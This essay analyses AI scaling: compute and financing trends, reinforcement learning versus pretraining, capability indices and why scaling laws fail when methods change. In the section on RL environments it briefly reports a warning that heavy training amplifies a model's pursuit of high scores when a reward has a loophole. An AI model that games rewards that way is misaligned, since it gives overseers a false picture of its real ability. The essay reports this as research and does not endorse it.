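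The fastest growth of the 2010s, when training compute rose roughly tenfold a year, could not have lasted. If chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, tenfold growth in compute makes training about seven times as expensive every year. At that rate, if a training run cost $10 million in 2020, its successor in 2026 would have cost more than $1 trillion. Thompson and colleagues made a similar argument about the price of each gain in accuracy.

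But the slowdown was mild. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute later grew four- to fivefold a year. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest known models of early 2025 took about a thousand times as much. If growth had been tenfold a year, they would have taken 100 times more compute still. CSET's *Scaling AI* also suggested that demand for the largest models was limited, which looks wrong given what companies have spent since.

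### Spending in 2026

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest networks of data centers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their investment rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth from then until 2030. But their forecasts have been much too low lately. The Next Web (2026) reported that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

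For years these companies could pay for data centers with cash from their businesses. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23 percent. If these trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Amazon was just reaching it. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. But they increasingly have to raise cash elsewhere, and Alphabet, for example, has sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

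AI developers depend even more on outside money. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease and another $15.2 billion for the data centers. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

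That was in August. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Lower share prices don't cancel loans that companies have already arranged, but they make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares. A collapse in AI demand could also weaken the guarantees, because Broadcom and Google, which supports the data center leases, both earn money from AI and could be hurt at the same time as Anthropic.

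### Why spending cannot keep multiplying

Even if investors regain their confidence, they cannot increase spending several-fold every year for long. Epoch's May analysis put global AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of US economic output. If investment reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then only doubled every year, it would be $32 trillion in 2032, about as much as the US economy produces in a year today. Growth that fast could continue only if AI made the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

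Developers could still get more compute every year even if spending stopped growing. Suppose investment has been rising by 70 percent a year while chips improve by 30 percent per dollar, so that companies buy 2.2 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If spending then goes flat, companies still buy 30 percent more computing power each year than the year before, and the old chips keep running. Total computing power grows by about 71 percent in the first year, 54 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third, then gradually approaches 30 percent a year. After five years it is about 7 times as large, compared with 53 times if spending had kept rising. Companies would have to retire some old chips, so the real increase would be somewhat smaller.

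### Forecasts of a slowdown

Leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In the May analysis, Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry. Josh You expected a slowdown within a few years unless AI transforms the economy, but no "wall" in 2029, because companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

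Construction times may slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that investors want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one or two years, and building a chip factory takes four or five. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On the old trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

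So far, investors have not waited. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. Companies can also build data centers faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days. The forecast could still be right, because the longest delays arise when companies need new chip factories. A developer could also delay a slowdown in training compute by moving chips from other work, which Epoch thought might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

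*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. That date is plausible if most of the growth has to come from better chips. Six years of fourfold annual growth increases compute about 4,000 times, an increase that would take about 25 years at 1.4-fold a year.

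A slowdown in compute could also delay new abilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. In one case based on OpenAI's own projection of its compute, systems that complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The model assumes that better algorithms also depend on investment in compute. The delay would be shorter if AI systems could keep improving their own software without more chips, a possibility the model excludes.

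## Whether reinforcement learning gets around the limits of pretraining

A developer short of text or compute for pretraining can put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which needs tasks and a way to grade them but very little new text. RL also teaches models to reason at length before answering, which uses computing power on every question. Leading developers have expanded both RL and this reasoning since 2024, and their models have improved far more than one would expect from pretraining loss alone.

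### How a model learns from rewards

RL is simplest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" among the three main ways to make a pretrained model useful.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure. The model tries each of 48 mathematics problems 16 times, and can write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. A program marks every answer and subtracts the average mark for that problem. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, no attempt differs from the average,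 so the model learns nothing from that problem. The whole training set has only about 53,000 problems, which the model goes through several times, so nearly all the text it learns from is text it wrote itself.

Office work and large software projects need a more elaborate setup, called an RL environment. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slides. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practice in and hires consultants and designers to write the grading rules. For programming, such companies buy collections of real code that include bugs and the engineers' fixes. Good environments are expensive, and Anthropic runs thousands of them. Kaplan warns that when a reward has a loophole, heavy training amplifies the model's tendency to pursue a high score.

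RL also extracts much less information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model finds out the correct token at every step. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Patel, in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, compares the two for an answer one token long. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, then

- pretraining provides −log₂ p bits of information
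- RL provides at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the correct one. Seeing the correct token, as in pretraining, gives it 16.6 bits of information. Being told only whether its choice was right, as in reinforcement learning (RL), gives it about 0.0002 bits on average, because the answer is almost always "wrong". When the model has a one in two chance of being correct, both give one bit. RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and pretraining has to bring it to that point.

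OpenAI's Pachocki sees RL mainly as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. He says GPT-4 was the company's first model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to train for that kind of reasoning.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest evidence that RL and longer reasoning add something is in the figures from Kaplan's December 2026 post, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The losses are comparable only within each company.

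| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan points out that a safety limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Still, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so better pretraining also raised ability.

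According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits it measured loss on a small amount of text, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its loss curve is an artifact of the measurement. But Anthropic measured its three Sonnet models separately and found the same pattern. Their losses were equal, while the score rose by 10.5 points.

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Epoch AI gives the basic equation for a closely related index:

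P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. A computer finds the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model can therefore get a score without taking every test.

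On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, has 150. The units are somewhat arbitrary, and ten points near 130 may not mean the same gain in ability as ten points near 180. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings, so comparisons between the two companies' models are less precise than comparisons between models from the same company.

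### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

The table can't separate the effects of RL and longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 have both. Ord tried to separate them in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test scores against the number of tokens it used, and estimated what it would have scored with as few tokens as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that both models came from the same pretrained model. Anthropic has since published equal losses for the two, which supports this assumption, though two different models could also have the same loss.

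On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL raised scores by 6 percentage points when the reasoning stayed the same length, and reasoning up to 30 times as long raised them by another 28. Longer reasoning accounted for 82 percent of the gain on that test, 63 percent on a test of graduate-level science and 92 percent on practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

These percentages are easy to misread, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. RL made the longer reasoning worthwhile. The split is more useful for understanding cost, because a developer pays for RL once, while the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

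### When progress sped up

Epoch AI calculated that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. In a report of April 2026, it tested whether this acceleration was real, using four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and a programming test called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the results up to a given date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

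On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. This suggests that RL mainly improves the kinds of work developers train on. The market for environments also supports this,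 because developers would have less reason to buy a separate environment for each program if practice in one carried over well to others.

Looking at each company separately, the blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's then roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and led the field for a time afterward, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speedup for the industry.

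People have explained the two speedups differently. The evaluation group METR studied the later one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of it to AI systems doing AI research. Nostalgebraist suspects the speedup was the effect of large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic a year late.

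Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But late RL is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's pretraining loss, which RL does not affect, also began to fall faster in 2026.

### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL responds to compute. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. For a fixed model and fixed training data, it followed an S-shaped curve:

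R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 1, the model has made 91 percent of its total gain at ten times C_mid and 99 percent at a hundred times.

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so every such curve must level off. But the best recipe had a ceiling of only 0.61. Fixing a rounding problem had raised it from 0.52. One program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding made the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer largely removed the difference. Changing the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates also raised the ceiling considerably.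 Several other popular refinements mostly helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

These limits depend on the method. Careful measurements of the first recipe would have led to a forecast ceiling of 0.52, which a change in rounding would have made wrong. But forecasts worked well within one stable recipe. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted the results up to 100,000. That is only a doubling, so it doesn't show whether such curves hold over the much larger increases that developers plan.

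The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover these experiments, reports that a larger model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who stops improving pretraining may therefore gain less from RL too. The equation assumes a fixed set of problems, so its ceiling doesn't apply to gains from adding new ones.

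### The price of further gains

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that cost will stop the growth of RL before any such ceiling does. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, half as steep a rise on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart that includes o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent for a 10,000-fold increase.

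Earlier gains from scaling up RL took little extra compute because RL began as such a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

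Ord also roughly estimated how much RL would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times the pretraining compute. Others had estimated that 1,000 times as much reasoning would have the same effect. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning does, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold. Scaling up from Grok 4 by that much would take a training run that used five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap growth in RL, after which developers would have to rely on longer and more expensive answers.

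*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) links the poor returns to the shortage of information in RL. It estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in RL than in pretraining. But a constant difference in efficiency, however large, can't explain why RL gains rise more slowly. If RL always needed 10,000 times the compute, its curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but be just as steep. For the curve to be flatter, the difference has to grow as training continues.

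Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to both halves of the argument. The estimate of RL's returns rests on a few points from charts without numbers on the axis, and the company they describe was probably not yet trying to use RL compute efficiently. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. If OpenAI's recipe improved by that much, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 100, but those experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs.

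Epoch also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, though part of this may reflect small models that do better on tests than in real use. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. People who want the newest abilities still pay the high initial price.

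Many customers seem willing to use more of these models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that weekly requests to large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. The study counts requests, so it doesn't show whether the revenue covers the cost of answering them.

Models have kept getting more capable since Ord's forecast, with no sign of a slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index in November 2026, 27 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. That is a gain of about 17 points a year. But part of the gain must have come from better pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining loss was 0.761, against 0.902 for o3, and Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about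 seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

ChinaTalk attributes all the improvement between releases of the same generation to post-training. Anthropic's figures are a counterexample, with a loss of 0.248 for Fable 5.1 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

The results of 2026 therefore don't show that RL could have kept up this pace by itself, and Ord may still be right about its cost. Lambert said in November 2026 that few groups could still afford complete post-training at the leading edge, much as had happened with pretraining by early 2023. Ord's broader worry, that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, looks less convincing now that pretraining is improving again. But Kaplan credits recent gains mainly to better algorithms, so they may not answer a worry about compute.

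### What the forecasters missed

Forecasters who extended pretraining trends in 2023 and 2024 were right about pretraining, as GPT-4.5 showed, but they wrongly assumed that pretraining alone was enough to predict ability. A forecaster who knew in advance that o3 would have a loss of 0.902 would have expected it to be about as good as GPT-4o and worse than GPT-4.5. Extending the old ECI trend would have given 8 points a year, about half the actual rate.

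If a paradigm shift means that the old scaling laws no longer predict results, RL brought one for forecasts of ability but not for forecasts of loss. RL is better described as a new input to the same method. Developers stopped using the LSTM when the transformer replaced it, but they apply RL to the same kind of network after the same kind of pretraining. RL also works better when the pretrained model is better.

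The new input was also partly foreseeable. Ord cites estimates from 2021 and 2023, before o1, of how much computing at the time of use could substitute for training. Researchers made these estimates while others were forecasting from pretraining alone. The 2021 estimate came from board games, and neither could be used to predict when RL would teach language models to make good use of long reasoning. The estimates gave forecasters reason to allow for faster progress than the pretraining trend implied, but not to predict a doubling in 2024.

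## Whether scaling laws hold when the method changes

Scaling laws work best when a developer uses the same method at a larger scale. The best-known success is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI used the method it planned for GPT-4 to train smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a curve to their losses and extended it, correctly predicting GPT-4's final loss.

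Even when the training method stays the same, scaling forecasts depend on careful tuning. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, fitted a curve to runs of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and used it to plan a 901-million-parameter model trained with about three times as much compute. They trained that model once, and its loss of 2.943 was on the predicted trend. They had tuned the settings of the fitted runs separately for each model size, and curves fitted to their other runs extrapolated poorly.

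### How two careful studies disagreed

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both trained transformers of many sizes to find how best to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and text. Kaplan et al. found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, while Hoffmann et al. found that both grew as about C^0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first result implies a model about 155 times as large trained on about 6.5 times as much text, and the second implies increasing both about 32 times.

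Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted accordingly. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens, or about half a token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Under the later formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with about 30 to 45 percent of Gopher's compute, depending on which published constants one uses.

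Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and often measured the loss partway through. A run planned to stop at that point would have finished lowering its learning rate and reached a lower loss, so these measurements made short runs look worse than they could have been. Kaplan and colleagues had tested several schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant."

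Later work suggests that the schedule was not the main problem. Porian and colleagues reproduced the earlier result and then corrected one feature at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from the earlier result's raw exponent of 0.88, which the original team had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
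| Settings close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the arithmetic in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warmup, but tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities, understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup, a period at the start when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Small models also made only a few hundred updates, because each batch held more than 500,000 tokens. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run hardly changed the exponent, and the final version reached 0.50 without ever lowering the learning rate.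 Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave the right advice but were probably mistaken about why the earlier study was wrong.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how the earlier study counted parameters. It omitted the embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers, which makes up much of a small model but very little of a large one. In a test with five tiny models, the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings and 0.74 without them. The two explanations overlap. Both concern errors that fade as models grow, and most of the models in the 2020 study were too small for the errors to fade.

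The study's curve for loss against compute was more accurate than its advice on model size. Porian and colleagues found that poor tuning had made the loss look too high, while omitting a layer from the compute count had made the compute look too low, and the two errors nearly cancelled. A forecaster could have used the curve to predict the loss of larger models quite well and still have wasted half the compute budget by choosing the wrong model size.

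The mistaken exponent also produced a mistaken limit. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would contradict each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, where the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed for the amount of text used. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point, at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The largest known training runs of early 2025 used about 350 times that much compute, and one of them, GPT-4.5, still lowered OpenAI's loss. Most of the contradiction disappears if the amount of text grows as fast as model size.

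All of this happened between two teams that used the same architecture and had ample resources and similar goals, and a new method would change far more than the warmup length.

### Shift and slope

When the loss is far from its floor, a better constant in the scaling law lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, which shifts the line down on a logarithmic chart. A better exponent makes the line steeper, so the advantage grows with scale.

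*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the first large survey, found that changes in method shifted the loss curve down but barely changed its slope. It used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For predicting words, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656 with respect to the amount of data. Two quite different speech recognizers shared an exponent of 0.299. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the loss of a character-level model by about 5 percent but barely changed the slope.

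A shift can still be valuable. With an exponent of 0.0656, lowering the loss by 5 percent has the same effect as using about 2.2 times as much data. If methods only ever shifted the line, researchers would miss very little by running small studies. Hestness and colleagues reached the same conclusion, suggesting that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones.

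Small tests can mislead when two methods' losses fall at different rates as compute grows. Suppose an old method's loss falls as C^−0.05 and a new one's as C^−0.06, where C is training compute, and that they tie at 10²⁰ FLOP. In a test at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method's loss is 7 percent higher, so a researcher would probably drop the method. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the new method's loss is 13 percent lower, and the old method would need 16 times the compute to match it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have often seen the best method at small scale lose its lead at larger scale.

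The 2017 survey could not settle whether slopes ever change, because its language models were all recurrent networks, like the LSTM, and the transformer was introduced only that year. When Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM on passages of 1,024 tokens, the two performed about equally well on tokens near the start, but the LSTM did worse on later ones. An LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can access each one directly. A comparison on short passages would therefore have shown little reason to switch to the transformer.

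It is less clear whether the transformer changed the overall slope. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, describe the same LSTM and transformer curves as nearly parallel, but Gundlach and colleagues later found a gap that widened with compute. Slopes are also hard to compare across studies because they depend on the fitted formula. According to Pearce and Song, the exponent for loss against compute was 0.057 in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, while the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies 0.178 with refitted constants. Much of the difference arises because only the later formula subtracts the irreducible loss. Showing that a new method has a steeper slope therefore requires fitting both methods in the same way over the same range.

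Even a fair comparison of methods applies only to the versions tested. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, studied a redesigned LSTM with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. It consistently reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. The team includes the design's inventors, who had good reason to tune it well, but the result still shows that the 2020 curves did not rule out a recurrent network that outperforms transformers.

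### Changing the data instead of the network

Hestness and colleagues suspected that a steeper slope might require changes to the data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed how such changes could work. Under a power law, lowering an error rate from 3 to 2 percent might take ten times as many examples, which suggests that most of the new examples are redundant. A developer could train on only the informative ones.

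"Beyond neural scaling laws" starts with the perceptron, a very simple network that learns a boundary between two groups. With random examples, its error follows a power law, falling as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Examples near the boundary are the hardest and usually the most informative. If a developer keeps a fixed share of the hardest examples, the error drops quickly at first and then returns to the power law. But if the developer keeps an ever smaller share of an ever larger pool, the error can fall exponentially. When the pool is small, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the model has to learn the basics first.

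The result depends on knowing which examples are hard. Sorscher and colleagues modeled mistakes in selection as an angle between the true boundary and the selector's estimate of it. With an error of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 percent of the pool brought no lasting benefit, and with 20 degrees the minimum was 46 percent. Once selection reached these minimums, the power law returned.

In practice, networks trained on three image collections beat the power law over the range tested. The gains were modest on ImageNet, where the best selection methods could discard about 20 percent of the images without lowering accuracy. A later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that such methods, which score each example and keep those with the best scores, cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 percent or less of the data. The theory predicts the largest gains when selection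 is that heavy.

These experiments used images, so they don't show that selecting examples would change the slope for language. Selection also needs a large pool to choose from, so it would help more with saving compute than with a shortage of text. But for the perceptron, the power law clearly depended partly on how people chose the examples, though it had looked like a property of the problem.

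### Bends in the curve

Some scaling curves change slope even though the method stays the same. Caballero and colleagues describe such curves with a formula that joins several power laws. With a single bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the amount of data, compute or parameters, and a is the level the error approaches. The curve bends at d, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. The slope is c₀ well before the bend and c₀ + c₁ well after it. On a benchmark of scaling experiments, this type of formula gave the best extrapolations for 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. The runner-up was best for 14 percent of image tasks and 10 percent of language tasks.

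The formula helps much less when all the data come from before the bend. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend they would have wanted to predict.

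For a fairly sharp bend, with f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1 in the formula, the error at half the scale where the bend occurs differs from a straight power law by only about 0.01 percent. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, changing only the random starting point altered the loss by about 0.02, or somewhat under 1 percent. Ordinary variation between training runs would therefore hide a difference as small as the one the bend produces at that scale.

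Scaling curves can also bend toward worse performance. In some experiments, performance declines as models get larger and then improves again, a pattern called double descent. A smooth record therefore cannot rule out a sudden improvement or slowdown. This risk is greater for forecasts of particular abilities than for forecasts of language models' average loss, which has followed a smooth curve over a very wide range.

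### From loss to ability

OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives an example of how extrapolating from earlier models can mislead. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, the company's models had been getting worse as they grew, so the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published data and found that downstream task performance closely followed a linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

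One problem is that a single average loss hides many different changes. A model might get much better at predicting the digits in a sum while its overall loss barely changes, because digits are rare. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tried to recover this information by training a neural network on individual token losses and a model's earlier scores. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were on average 44 percent better than those of the usual curves.

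Forecasts can also be accurate when conditions stay close to those used for the fit. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted results for inputs of up to 10,000 tokens and predicted results for longer ones, with errors of 0.006 for translation, 0.017 for arithmetic and 0.067 for common-sense reasoning. This is useful for extending a known model to longer documents, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would predict the performance of a model trained in another way.

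The relationship between a model's loss on training text and its loss on test tasks seems to hold under some changes of method. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that a shifted power law connects the two losses across different models, tokenizers and training settings, and even for Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

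A forecaster could therefore use the old relationship for a new architecture trained on the same text, if the architecture's loss is known. The relationship would be less reliable for a method that learns from synthetic text or a different selection of documents. It also wouldn't account for abilities that a developer adds after pretraining, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3.

### What sets the slope

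A good theory of where exponents come from might show which changes of method could alter them. The best-known proposal ties the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data. Sharma and Kaplan start from a network that has to learn a smooth function of d quantities:

1. The network divides the space of inputs into N small cubes and fits a flat surface in each one. N stands for the number of parameters.
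2. If each cube has sides of length s, covering the space takes N = s^(−d) cubes.
3. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by about s². The loss depends on the square of that error, so it is about s⁴.
4. Writing s in terms of N gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Halving the sides of the cubes cuts the loss to a sixteenth. This takes four times as many parameters in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in fifty. The slope of loss against parameters is therefore very shallow for high-dimensional problems.

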